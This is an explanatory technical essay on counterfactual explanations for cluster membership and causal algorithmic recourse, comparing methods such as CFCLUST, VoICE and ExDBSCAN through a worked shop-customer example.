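*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a person can use a score to predict how the model will respond to a small change. Its theorem applies to scores that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete scores add up, over all features, to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for a comparison group, called the baseline. Linear, in the paper's sense, means that when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

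Suppose a person uses such a score to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let the specificity be the probability that she is right in the worst case among models whose output rises, and the sensitivity the same probability among models whose output falls. Then, under two assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a person uses an importance score to predict whether a model's output will rise or fall, and she is right at least 80 per cent of the time whenever it falls, then for some models whose output rises she will be right at most 20 per cent of the time (or arbitrarily close to that). She could do equally well by ignoring the score and guessing "falls" 80 per cent of the time.

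With only one feature, a complete score is the output for this person minus the average output. If two models both give her a 50 per cent chance of belonging to B, and both give an average of 30 per cent, her score is 20 percentage points in either case. But near her present spending, one model's output could rise as spending increases while the other's falls, as long as the models differ enough elsewhere for the averages to match.

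The two assumptions allow such differences. The first is that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the person asks about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour she is considering near her own case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. This theorem can apply to any case, whereas the theorem by Fokkema and colleagues concerns places where the right direction switches.

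A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one simple family of models with a single feature, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction of the model's response little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. These experiments give stronger evidence than the theorem does that the problem affects networks people actually train.

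A plain k-means rule is not a rich model, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the analyst explains the distance to a cluster's centre instead of the hard label, SHAP values can even reveal the centre exactly. Let the output be minus the squared distance to the centre, so that a higher output means closer. If x is the customer's spending, c the spending at the centre and X the spending of a randomly chosen shopper, the SHAP value of spending is

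E(X²) − x² + 2c(x − E(X))

where E stands for the average over all shoppers. For the customer and cluster B, with spending in tens of euros, this is 47.67 − 9 + 2 × 10 × (3 − 6), or about −21.3. An analyst who knows the two averages can solve the equation for c and get 10, which is 100 euros. Repeating this for both features and all three clusters yields every centre, and therefore every border. The method fails only for a customer whose value equals the average, because c then drops out of the formula.

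The example shows that the theorem depends on how little one knows about the model. Someone who knows that the rule is k-means can learn far more from a score than someone who has to allow for any possible model. A customer who sees only "−21.3" still can't do this calculation, and an analyst who has the k-means model doesn't need to, because they can look up the centres.

The theorem applies when the analyst explains a neural network trained to copy the clusters, or clusters formed by a neural network. It doesn't strictly cover surrogates made of decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, but these have a different problem. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if some features nearly duplicate each other, no ranking taken from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the order of such features can flip up to half of the time. One copy of the surrogate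 might then rank a patient's blood pressure as the most important feature, while another ranks a closely related feature first.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and looking at the model's output. For a model that has ten features and an output that can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a meaningful response to a 5 per cent change more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. That would be slow for a large network but takes almost no time for k-means, which only compares a few distances. The individual curves are also made by changing a feature and looking at the output.

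### Explanations that are not meant as advice

An importance score can be useful even if it doesn't show a person what to do. Wachter and colleagues name three purposes of an explanation, which are to help a person understand, contest or alter a decision. Only the last requires advice on what to do. A person who wants to contest a decision may only need to know which of her data mattered. Without that, they point out, she might have to search tens of thousands of records for a mistake. If the shop's customer learns that spending mattered most, she can first check whether the shop recorded all of her purchases.

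Auditing is a separate purpose, and Wachter and colleagues consider counterfactuals insufficient for it because they don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. An auditor wants to know about features that nobody can change, which an explanation restricted to actionable features would leave out. For example, if gender has a high score in a lender's clustering, an applicant can't act on that information, but it is very important to a regulator.

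In 2017, Wachter and colleagues also argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since found "a genuine right to an explanation" in it, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information she received from the assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

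The Court of Justice held that such a person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. For profiling like that in the Austrian case, the national court "could" find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The judgment therefore permits explanations that resemble counterfactuals but doesn't require them.

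The ruling also doesn't establish a right to advice. According to the judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Telling a woman that she would have got the contract if she had been ten years older could help her do that, although she can't change her age.

Clustering can fall under the ruling, because the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, preferences or behaviour, whether or not the data are labelled. But the right applies only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender that automatically refuses everyone in a certain cluster would probably have to explain the refusal, but a shop that sends premium offers to one segment probably would not have to explain its choice. The shop's customer would then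 learn about the 83.75 euros only if the shop chose to tell her.

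## Counterfactual explanations of cluster membership

A counterfactual explanation would give the shop's customer what an importance score leaves out, namely an amount of spending and a number of categories that would put her in cluster B. For a case x and a target cluster t, the task is to find the changed case z that solves

minimise d(x, z) subject to f(z) = t and zⱼ = xⱼ for every frozen feature j

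Here d is a distance, f is the assignment rule, and a frozen feature is one that must keep its value. Four methods for explaining cluster membership with counterfactuals appeared between September 2024 and July 2026. All four keep the existing clusters fixed and reassign the changed case.

### What makes a counterfactual useful

A counterfactual is valid if the changed case falls in the target cluster. It should also stay close to the original, change few features, describe a case that could exist, and leave alone any features the person can't change. These demands often conflict. The closest valid case usually changes every feature a little, although the person might prefer to change one feature a lot. It also lies on the border of the target cluster, where cases are least typical of it.

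A close counterfactual can be absurd. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, explain a classifier that predicts whether a house costs at least 160,000 dollars. For one house above that price, the closest counterfactual had a second floor five times the size of the first. They then required the second floor to be no larger than the first. The new counterfactual had two floors of equal size, but it was also absurd, because the model put it in the cheaper class even though it had almost twice the living area of the original house.

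The list of frozen features also depends on the person. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish the features a person can't change from their preferences among the rest. They ask people to rank or score the possible changes before computing a recommendation. Where the four clustering methods allow frozen features, the analyst supplies the list, and every other feature counts as changeable.

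### Two claims to be first

In September 2024, Spagnol and colleagues described their method as the first, to their knowledge, to use counterfactuals specifically for cluster assignments. Four months later, Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025) opened the abstract of *Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering* by writing that counterfactuals had "not yet been considered in the context of clustering". The abstract of the conference version, published under the same title (Vardakas, Karra and colleagues, 2025), no longer opens with that statement.

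Both claims also need qualifying, because *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) had already used counterfactuals to explain how groups of points on a learned map differ. However, its explanations apply to whole groups, so they would show which change turns low spenders into high spenders in general, but not what a particular customer would need to do.

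### Searching with only a yes or no

Spagnol and colleagues start from BayCon, a program that searches for counterfactuals for supervised models. It rates every candidate z by a product of three scores between 0 and 1:

F = S_f · S_x · S_y

S_f is the share of features that keep their value. S_x measures closeness as 1 minus the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's range. S_y measures how near the model's output is to the desired one. BayCon tests some candidates, trains a random forest to predict F for untested ones, and then tests those with the largest expected improvement.

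For a hard label, S_y is 1 inside the target cluster and 0 outside it. Since the scores are multiplied, F is also 0 outside it. Suppose BayCon varies only the customer's spending. F is 0 at 40 euros and still 0 at 83 euros. At 84 euros she is in B, and F jumps to 0.37 (half her features are unchanged, S_x is 0.73 and S_y is 1). Until the search happens to hit B, it has no signal of whether it is getting closer.

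Soft scores can provide that signal. For k-means, Spagnol and colleagues let S_y rise as a candidate approaches the centre of the target cluster:

S_y = 1 − (distance to the centre − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the smallest and largest distances between the centre and the cluster's own members. They set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A candidate farther out than every member therefore still gets 0, so this formula widens the area in which the search has guidance but doesn't cover the whole space. For HDBSCAN, they use the membership probabilities that its software package computes.

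Their model-agnostic version replaces both scores with a classifier. A procedure called MMD-critic first picks 20% of each cluster's members. Of these, 80% are prototypes, which are typical of the data, and the rest are criticisms, which the prototypes represent badly. Spagnol and colleagues then train a classifier on the selected cases by self-training, which starts from a few labelled cases and adds the classifier's own predicted labels to the training data. S_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the target cluster.

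They tested all three versions on five datasets. The table gives the share of runs in which the search found at least one counterfactual within 15 minutes.

| Dataset and algorithm | Yes-or-no score | Model-agnostic soft score | Soft score made for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Biodeg, k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine, k-means | 77% | 90% | 100% |
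| Customer, HDBSCAN | 63% | 100% | 77% |
| Churn, HDBSCAN | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The model-agnostic score never did worse than the yes-or-no score. (The paper gives the gain for Diabetes as 33 percentage points, but it is 23.) Each percentage is based on only ten cases, explained three times each, so the gain for Churn is three runs out of 30. The cases came only from the two largest clusters, and the target was always the other of the two. The results are therefore weak evidence about small clusters, which are probably harder to reach.

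Soft scores also cut the average time to the first counterfactual from 21 seconds to 4 on the Customer data, but roughly doubled it on the Wine data. Training the classifier on 5 per cent of each cluster instead of 20 per cent made little difference except on the Customer data, where the share of successful runs fell from 100 to 87 per cent. Spagnol and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a user study as a limitation.

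The counterfactuals changed few features, about two of eight for Diabetes and three of 41 for Biodeg, because S_f is higher when fewer features change. But if every feature changes, even slightly, S_f and F are both 0. For data with few features, F can therefore fail to identify the best counterfactual. With a limit of 70 euros, for example, the shop's customer has to change both features to reach B, so every way of reaching B gets the lowest possible score.

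### A formula for k-means and Gaussian clusters

For k-means, the search is unnecessary. Vardakas and colleagues derive the answer from the two cluster centres in a method they call CFCLUST. The border between the source centre mₛ and the target centre mₜ consists of all points equally far from both. With v = mₛ − mₜ and c = (‖mₛ‖² − ‖mₜ‖²)/2, the border is the set of points where z·v = c, and the point on it closest to x is

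z = x − ((x·v − c) / ‖v‖²) v

For the customer at (3, 4) and target B, v is (−8, 0), c is −48 and x·v is −24. The fraction is 24/64, or 0.375, which gives z = (6, 4). To freeze a feature, one keeps its value and applies the same calculation to the others. If the two centres are identical in all the remaining features, there is no direction in which to move the point, and the method returns no answer.

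Under the answer (6, 4), the customer would spend 60 euros and keep buying from four categories. Her squared distance would then be 20 to the centres of A and B but only 1 to the centre of C, so she would be assigned to C. The formula contains only the centres of A and B, so it can't account for C.

CFCLUST also has a plausibility factor ε, which moves the answer past the border onto the target's side. For this customer the answer becomes (6 + 4ε, 4). A factor of 0.6 would take her to 84 euros, which is in B, but the method gives no reason to choose 0.6. A larger factor doesn't always make the answer more plausible. With ε = 2, she would have to spend 140 euros, more than any shopper on record.

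The factor had a more obvious benefit on images of handwritten digits. Vardakas and colleagues clustered the images into ten groups and moved a zero towards the group that consisted mostly of twos. With ε = 0, the result was a blend of a zero and a two. As they raised ε, it became a recognisable two.

The third cluster is not a problem if the customer only wants to leave A. Vardakas and colleagues suggest computing an answer for each possible target cluster and keeping the closest. For her this is (3.4, 4.3), on the border with C. She would meet no other border sooner in any direction, so no other cluster can lie in between, and the answer is always correct. She would have to spend 34 euros and buy from slightly more categories, but this would not get her the premium offers.

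Gaussian clusters usually have curved borders. A case lies on the border if both clusters give it the same density, weighted by their shares of the data. If no features are frozen, the closest point on such a border has the form

z = (I − λD)⁻¹(x − λd)

where I is the identity matrix, and D and d follow from the centres and covariance matrices of the two clusters. Only the number λ is unknown. Substituting z into the equation for the border leaves a single equation for λ, which a computer solves numerically. Depending on the shapes of the clusters, it can have one solution, several or none.

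CFCLUST needs only the model's parameters, not the customers' records, and it takes less than a thousandth of a second. Vardakas and colleagues compared it with two programs made for classifiers. DiCE took between 0.04 and 0.7 seconds per counterfactual, and a method guided by prototypes took between one and twelve minutes. To use these programs, the researchers replaced the clustering with a classifier that had exactly the same border. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models Based on Their Equivalence to Classification Models* (Karra, Vardakas and colleagues, 2025) also uses this equivalence.

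CFCLUST's counterfactuals were generally the closest, as one would expect from a formula for the closest point. But the classifier distinguished only between the source and target clusters, so the comparison couldn't detect counterfactuals that fell into a third cluster, even though three of the five datasets had at least three clusters.

### Aiming at the whole cluster

In July 2026, Fawley and de Amorim (2026), in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, corrected this weakness. Their method, VoICE, finds the closest point in the target's whole Voronoi cell instead of on a single border. With spending s in tens of euros and g categories, cluster B consists of all points that meet two conditions:

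- s ≥ 6 (at least as close to B as to A)
- 8s − 6g ≥ 43 (at least as close to B as to C)

CFCLUST used only the first. The point closest to (3, 4) that satisfies both is (6.44, 1.42), at a distance of 4.3 instead of 3. Finding this point is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves quickly even with many clusters and features.

Artelt and Hammer had solved the same problem for supervised models in 2019. The classifiers they studied give each case the label of its nearest prototype, as k-means assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre. They, too, required the counterfactual to be closer to the target prototype than to any prototype with a different label, and they allowed features to be frozen and values to be limited.

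To measure how often the single border is insufficient, Fawley and de Amorim ran both methods on ten datasets, using every case, every possible target cluster and 50 runs of k-means. In the resulting 26.3 million comparisons, CFCLUST reached the intended cluster 80.6 per cent of the time, while VoICE always reaches it by construction. When CFCLUST failed, it also understated the necessary change by about 15 per cent on average.

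About 96 per cent of the comparisons come from a single large dataset on diabetes, so the overall figure mostly reflects that dataset. The average of the ten datasets' success rates is 83.3 per cent. CFCLUST can't fail on the three datasets that have only two clusters, because there is no third cluster to land in. On the other seven, its success rate ranges from 69 to 86 per cent and averages 76. An analyst who has several clusters and needs CFCLUST to reach a particular one should therefore expect roughly one wrong answer in four.

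The valid point (6.44, 1.42) is still odd advice, because no shopper in the data buys from fewer than two categories. The full version of VoICE prevents this by keeping each feature between its lowest and highest observed values. The table shows how the customer's answer depends on the conditions. Each answer lies on a border, so she would have to go slightly past it to change clusters.

| Condition | Spending | Categories | Resulting cluster |
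|---|---|---|---|
| Only the border between A and B counts | 60.00 euros | 4 | C |
| Closest point of B | 64.40 euros | 1.42 | B |
| Closest point of B within observed values | 68.75 euros | 2 | B |
| Number of categories frozen | 83.75 euros | 4 | B |
| Spending frozen | no answer | no answer | none |

Full VoICE also shrinks the target region towards its centre, so that answers lie farther from the border. The shrinking stops when the region would lose a current member, so a single member near the border is enough to stop it early. In the five main datasets, the region typically kept 86 to 99 per cent of its width, so most answers probably remain fairly close to the border.

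Once VoICE has found an answer, it calculates how much further the case could move in the same direction. If the customer keeps buying from four categories, she stays in B at any spending from 83.75 to 110 euros, the highest observed value. This range may be more useful to her than the exact minimum, since few people can control their monthly spending to the cent.

### Changing fewer features

The closest counterfactuals from VoICE changed between 99.4 and 100 per cent of the features in the five main datasets, so an explanation for a patient with 30 measurements would list changes to all 30. This happens because VoICE uses Euclidean distance, which is smaller for several small changes than for one large change.

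A different distance can give advice that requires fewer changes. Artelt and Hammer add up the absolute changes instead of their squares. For the shop's customer, the closest point of B would then be 83.75 euros and four categories, with a total change of 5.375 against 6.02 for (6.44, 1.42). She would have to change only her spending. Which advice is better depends on whether she would rather spend 19 euros more or give up some of the categories she buys from.

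VoICE keeps the same distance measure but restricts which features can vary in the search. It ranks the features by importance and lets only the first one vary, then the first two, and so on until it finds a counterfactual. On average, the counterfactuals changed 1.8 of the four features in Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and 3.9 of the 30 in a breast cancer dataset.

Fawley and de Amorim call the result the smallest set of features that works, but VoICE can miss that set because it tests only sets from the top of the ranking. If categories ranked first in the shop example, VoICE would test changing them alone, which doesn't work, and would next allow both features to change. It would never test changing spending alone, although that works.

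The ranking comes from feature weights, which can also be used in the clustering and the distance. The weighting method gives low weights to features that vary a lot within clusters, and it worked poorly on data with yes-or-no features. In the diabetes dataset, it put all the weight on whether a person had had a stroke. A counterfactual for clusters formed this way has to change that fact, so it offers no useful advice. Fawley and de Amorim treat these datasets as stress tests and leave them out of their main results.

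### When too much is frozen

Freezing features can make the target unreachable, as the last row of the customer's table shows. Fawley and de Amorim froze features at random to measure how often this happens.

| Dataset | Features | Clusters | Answer found with 25% frozen | 50% frozen | 75% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 24.0% |
| Penguins | 4 | 3 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 24.7% |
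| Wholesale customers | 6 | 3 | 94.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Wine | 13 | 3 | 100% | 98.7% | 39.3% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 88.7% |

With three-quarters of the features fixed, an iris has only one feature left to vary, so it can move only along a line, which often misses the target cluster. A breast cancer case still has seven or eight features to vary. Its target is also easier to reach because the dataset has only two clusters, separated by a single border. Changing almost any free feature far enough would cross that border, but VoICE doesn't search beyond the lowest and highest observed values.

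These percentages describe the geometry of the clusters, not anyone's real options. The researchers froze features at random, but the features people can't change, such as age, may be the ones that separate the clusters. Fawley and de Amorim warn that for datasets like these, which include data on flowers, frozen features are not "claims about real-world recourse".

Finding no counterfactual can be useful. A customer who can't spend more, for example, would learn that no number of categories will get her into B.

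### Moving into a DBSCAN cluster

Neither formula applies to DBSCAN, whose clusters have no centres. Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026), in *ExDBSCAN*, keep the usual added rule, which places a changed case in the cluster of a core point within the radius ε. The shortest way in is therefore to head for the nearest core point q and stop as soon as the remaining distance equals the radius:

z = x + (1 − ε/d(x, q)) (q − x)

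DBSCAN with a radius of 2 and a minimum of one neighbour also divides the six shoppers into A, B and C, and all six are core points. The new customer is in A because she is exactly 2 away from the shopper at (3, 2). The nearest core point of B is (9, 2), at a distance of 6.32. To join B, she has to move 68 per cent of the way to that point, which brings her within the radius at about (7.1, 2.63), or 71 euros and 2.6 categories.

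ExDBSCAN freezes features by discarding every core point that differs from the case by more than the radius in those features alone. With her number of categories frozen at four, the customer is just close enough, and she needs to spend 90 euros to enter cluster B. If she bought from 4.5 categories, no amount of spending would take her into B, whereas under k-means spending more would always have been enough.

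Matthews and colleagues use housing data to explain why DBSCAN labelled a district of California as noise. The first counterfactual lowered the median age of the district's houses from 28 to 25.7 years. When they limited the decrease to two years, the first counterfactual was much more drastic. It left the age unchanged but raised the population from 329 to 977 and lowered the median income from about 77,000 to 55,000 dollars.

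ExDBSCAN can also return several counterfactuals, which should be close to the original case but different from one another. It connects core points that lie within the radius of each other and measures the distance D between two core points along these connections. The two ends of a crescent-shaped cluster are then far apart even if they nearly touch. To choose a set of k core points, it minimises

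E = Σ 1/D(qᵢ, qⱼ) + Σ d(x, qᵢ)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of chosen points and grows when two of them are close together. The second grows with the points' distance from the original case. Finding the set that minimises the total is computationally hard, so ExDBSCAN adds one point at a time, starting with the nearest. In tests on ten datasets, this gave the best possible set of four points in 87 per cent of cases and came within 5 per cent of the minimum in the rest.

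Matthews and colleagues prove that every ExDBSCAN counterfactual is valid because it lies within the radius of a core point of the target cluster. But a point can also lie within the radius of another cluster's core point, in which case the rule could assign it to either cluster. Suppose a shop clusters customers by spending alone, with a radius of 10 euros. One cluster ends with a core point at 40 euros, and the next begins with one at 55. ExDBSCAN's counterfactual for the customer at 40 would be to spend 45. That is 10 euros from the target cluster's core point, but only 5 from the core point of the cluster she wants to leave. The guarantee is therefore reliable only for clusters at least two radii apart.

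The researchers tested ExDBSCAN on 30 public datasets, asking for ten counterfactuals at a time. All its counterfactuals were valid by their rule, while BayCon with its yes-or-no score averaged 54 per cent validity across the datasets. DiCE, applied to a classifier trained on the cluster labels, scored 100 per cent on 23 datasets and zero on six, although the paper's text describes this variant both as perfect and as mostly below 50 per cent. On one of those six, DiCE scored 100 per cent after the researchers froze some features. Freezing features only reduces the number of possible counterfactuals, so some of the zeros were probably due to failed runs rather than a lack of valid counterfactuals.

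ExDBSCAN's score stayed at 100 per cent with up to half of the features frozen. This is surprising, because a case whose frozen features differ too much from those of every core point has no counterfactual. Either the sample contained no such cases or the score leaves them out.

The results for variety are even harder to interpret. The measure is a determinant that can't exceed 1 for ordinary distances, yet ExDBSCAN's average is above 1 on 29 of the 30 datasets, and no other method's average is above 1 on any of them. The scores are probably on different scales.

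Like VoICE, ExDBSCAN changes most features, between 63 and 100 per cent depending on the dataset, compared with 17 to 67 per cent for BayCon. Its counterfactuals also lie at the outer edge of the target cluster. On six datasets, their average score on a common outlier test was above the usual threshold of 1.5, so they were not typical members of that cluster.

### What the general method gives up

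Only the method of Spagnol and colleagues is model-agnostic. The other three each depend on how a particular algorithm defines a cluster.

| Method | Algorithms | Reaches the intended cluster | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spagnol and colleagues, model-agnostic version | Any | Not guaranteed; found an answer in 67 to 100% of runs | 8 to 22% |
| CFCLUST | K-means, Gaussian mixtures | For k-means, guaranteed only with two clusters | All in which the centres differ, unless frozen |
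| VoICE | K-means, with or without feature weights | Guaranteed if an answer exists | Nearly all, or fewer on request |
| ExDBSCAN | DBSCAN | Guaranteed if clusters are far enough apart | 63 to 100% |

The general method is flexible, but it relies on a classifier that only approximates the clustering. If the classifier is inaccurate in the gaps between clusters, it can steer the search in the wrong direction. Spagnol and colleagues report how often the search succeeded, but not how often the classifier agreed with the clustering on the altered cases. If the general method finds no counterfactual, it may have missed one, whereas VoICE fails only when none exists under the given conditions.

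A general search can also return a counterfactual that is farther away than necessary. Artelt and Hammer compared their exact method with two general search procedures on supervised models. For the simplest model on the breast cancer data, the average distance to the counterfactual was 1.96 with the exact method and about 3.3 with either search. For the most complicated type of model, the searches found no counterfactual in 5 to 60 per cent of cases.

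No published test compares the four methods directly. Fawley and de Amorim tested VoICE only against CFCLUST, which they call the only existing framework for k-means, although Spagnol and colleagues' method also covers k-means. Matthews and colleagues included BayCon but not the soft scores that Spagnol and colleagues had added to it. They correctly explain that HDBSCAN's probabilities are unavailable for DBSCAN, but the model-agnostic score doesn't need them. Their results therefore confirm that a yes-or-no signal is a poor guide, but don't show how much of the gap a classifier would have closed.

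There is little reason to accept an approximation for k-means, since the exact counterfactual takes a fraction of a second to compute. The general method is most useful for hierarchical clustering and other algorithms that have no exact method, though most of these also need an added rule for assigning new points to clusters.

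## When moving to another cluster is possible and worth wanting

The shop's customer spends 30 euros a month and buys from four categories. If her number of categories stays the same, she enters cluster B at 83.75 euros a month. This correctly describes the assignment rule, but it is sound advice only if she can raise her spending without changing anything else and would benefit from being in B.

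### When changing one feature changes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual shows people which values they need to reach, but not what to do to reach them. In their example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant who earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank could qualify with a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to her balance. She then qualifies, because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000, without the 25,000 raise that the counterfactual suggests.

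Calculating such side effects requires a structural causal model, which has one equation per feature. Each equation gives the feature's value from its causes and a remainder that stands for everything unrecorded. An intervention replaces one feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose that every extra 10 euros the shop's customer spends brings half a category more, because longer shopping trips take her past more shelves. With spending s in tens of euros and g categories, the equation is g = 0.5s + u. The effect of spending 83.75 euros follows in three steps:

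1. Work out her remainder from her present values: u = 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5.
2. Set s to 8.375.
3. Compute the other feature: g = 0.5 × 8.375 + 2.5, or about 6.69.

At (8.38, 6.69), her squared distance to the centre of C is 8.5, and to the centre of B it is 24.6. She would spend 53.75 euros more a month and end up in C, without the premium offers.

To be in B rather than C, she has to satisfy 8s − 6g ≥ 43. If she raises her spending by δ units, s becomes 3 + δ and g becomes 4 + δ/2, so the condition becomes 5δ ≥ 43. She therefore needs to spend 8.6 more units, rather than the 5.375 she would need if g stayed at 4. That takes her to (11.6, 8.3), or 116 euros and 8.3 categories, and no shopper on record spends that much or buys from that many categories. If each unit of spending added 4/3 of a category or more, she could never reach B by spending alone. The half category that each unit adds also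 makes C easier to reach, at about 34.50 euros instead of 36.25.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example of the same form. A borrower's income must exceed her expenditure by a fixed amount, but she spends part of any extra income. If she spends half of it, her income has to rise by twice as much as in the counterfactual, and if she spends all of it, no rise is enough.

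The original figure of 83.75 euros is still correct if the customer spends more and also keeps to four categories. But keeping to four categories is a second action, and it adds nothing to the distance in the counterfactual search. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features that differ in a counterfactual leads to that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others.

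It also matters whether an action replaces the existing influences on a feature or adds to them. If the customer limits herself to two categories, she reaches B at 68.75 euros. If she gives up two of her present categories but her extra spending still leads her to buy from new ones, she needs 92 euros and buys from about five.

Freezing a feature hides a similar distinction, between features that can't change at all, such as place of birth, and features that can't be edited directly but change as a result of other actions. A customer's loyalty balance, for example, rises when she spends more. Matthews and colleagues give the number of previous hospital visits as a feature that a counterfactual for a DBSCAN cluster should leave alone. A patient can't undo earlier visits, but a treatment that requires hospital appointments will add to the total. A counterfactual that combines the effects of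 that treatment with the old number of visits may therefore describe a patient who can't exist.

On German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for a 32-year-old man whom the model considered a risky customer. In the nearest counterfactual, he was six years older. The causal method recommended applying a year later for 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. For 50 such applicants, the actions derived from counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal ones with a logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. But the researchers fitted linear causal equations to the data and then treated them as true, so these figures show the benefit of causal advice when the causal model is right.

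### What the shop would have to know

The shop can't estimate the effect of half a category from its customer table. Spending and the number of categories are uncorrelated among its six original customers, so an analyst who fitted a straight line to them would estimate an effect of zero and again recommend 83.75 euros. The true effect could still be half a category if something unrecorded works in the opposite direction. For example, the biggest spenders may be wine collectors who ignore most of the shop.

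According to *FCx* (2026), causal constraints can come from experts, who state them as rules, or from algorithms that look for dependencies in the data. Either way, the analyst may get the causal equations wrong, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that more data can't always fix this. If an action affects other features, the analyst can't in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations.

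An example by Plečko and colleagues, recast here as a training course, shows why. Test scores form a bell curve around 0 without the course and an equally wide one around 1 with it. In one case, the course adds 1 point to everyone's score. In another, it reverses people's positions, so that someone who would be half a point above average without it is half a point below average with it. Suppose a person who scored 0.5 without the course needs 1 to pass. The course would take her to 1.5 in the first case and leave her at 0.5 in the second. Even a randomised experiment gives identical results in both cases, because no participant is tested both with and without the course.

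Karimi, von Kügelgen and their co-authors therefore replace the guarantee with a probability. One of their methods averages over many possible equations, assuming that the remainders follow a bell curve and are added to the rest of each equation. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. They tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven features. The table shows how often the recommended action worked under the true equations, for three types of lending model. Cost is the size of the change as a percentage of the features' ranges.

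| Treatment of the causal equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Cost (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations known | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fitted as straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Fitted as single curves | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect among similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

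The fitted equations probably have low success rates partly because the search looks for the smallest change that would work, which stops right at the border, where a small error is enough to miss it. The probabilistic methods include a safety margin, which partly explains why they require larger changes. All the methods were given the correct causal graph (the list of which features affect which), so the results don't show what happens when that list is wrong.

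The shop could use the same idea. If it considers every effect between zero and half a category equally likely, spending 100 euros would give the customer a 62 per cent chance of being in B. She would have to spend about 111 euros for a 90 per cent chance.

Even a correct equation leaves some uncertainty, because people's circumstances change between attempts. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who missed office hours and scored 0 in an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending office hours adds 1 point, so she would just pass if everything else stayed the same. But her sleep and stress will differ at the second attempt, and in their model this reduces her chance of passing to one half. They recommend collecting data on the same people before and after those people act. A shop already has monthly records of each customer, and it could give vouchers to a random selection of customers to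 measure how extra spending changes the number of categories they buy from.

No published method seems to do this for cluster membership. Existing counterfactual methods for clusters let the analyst freeze features, but they don't model how one feature affects another. Two recent papers combine causality with clustering, but neither shows how a member of one cluster could join another. *CaSPECT* (2026) groups cases using an estimated causal graph. In a dataset from a study of job training, it separated a cluster containing only people who had not received the training from a smaller one in which receiving it was feasible. *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (2025) looks for subgroups to estimate how a treatment's effect varies.

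At least for k-means, the main obstacle is that the shop lacks the causal equations, not that the mathematics is hard. If the equations are linear, the conditions for belonging to a cluster remain linear in the size of the action, as in the shop example. Standard software could then find the cheapest action much as it finds the closest counterfactual.

### Accepted or improved

Suppose a hospital admits only visitors who are unlikely to have Covid, and a model estimates this from their symptoms and other facts. An infected visitor could take cough drops, and the model would let her in. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use this example to distinguish acceptance, where the model's output changes, from improvement, where the real condition changes. Adapted to a clustering with assignment rule f and target cluster t, the two probabilities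 for a person x who takes action a are

acceptance: P(f(x′) = t | x, do(a))

improvement: P(y′ = 1 | x, do(a))

Here x′ and y′ are her features and her real condition after the action, and y′ = 1 means her condition is good. Causal recourse, as Karimi and his co-authors define it, selects the action that achieves acceptance with the least effort, and maximises neither quantity. It can therefore recommend the cough drops, since they do cause the symptoms to fade.

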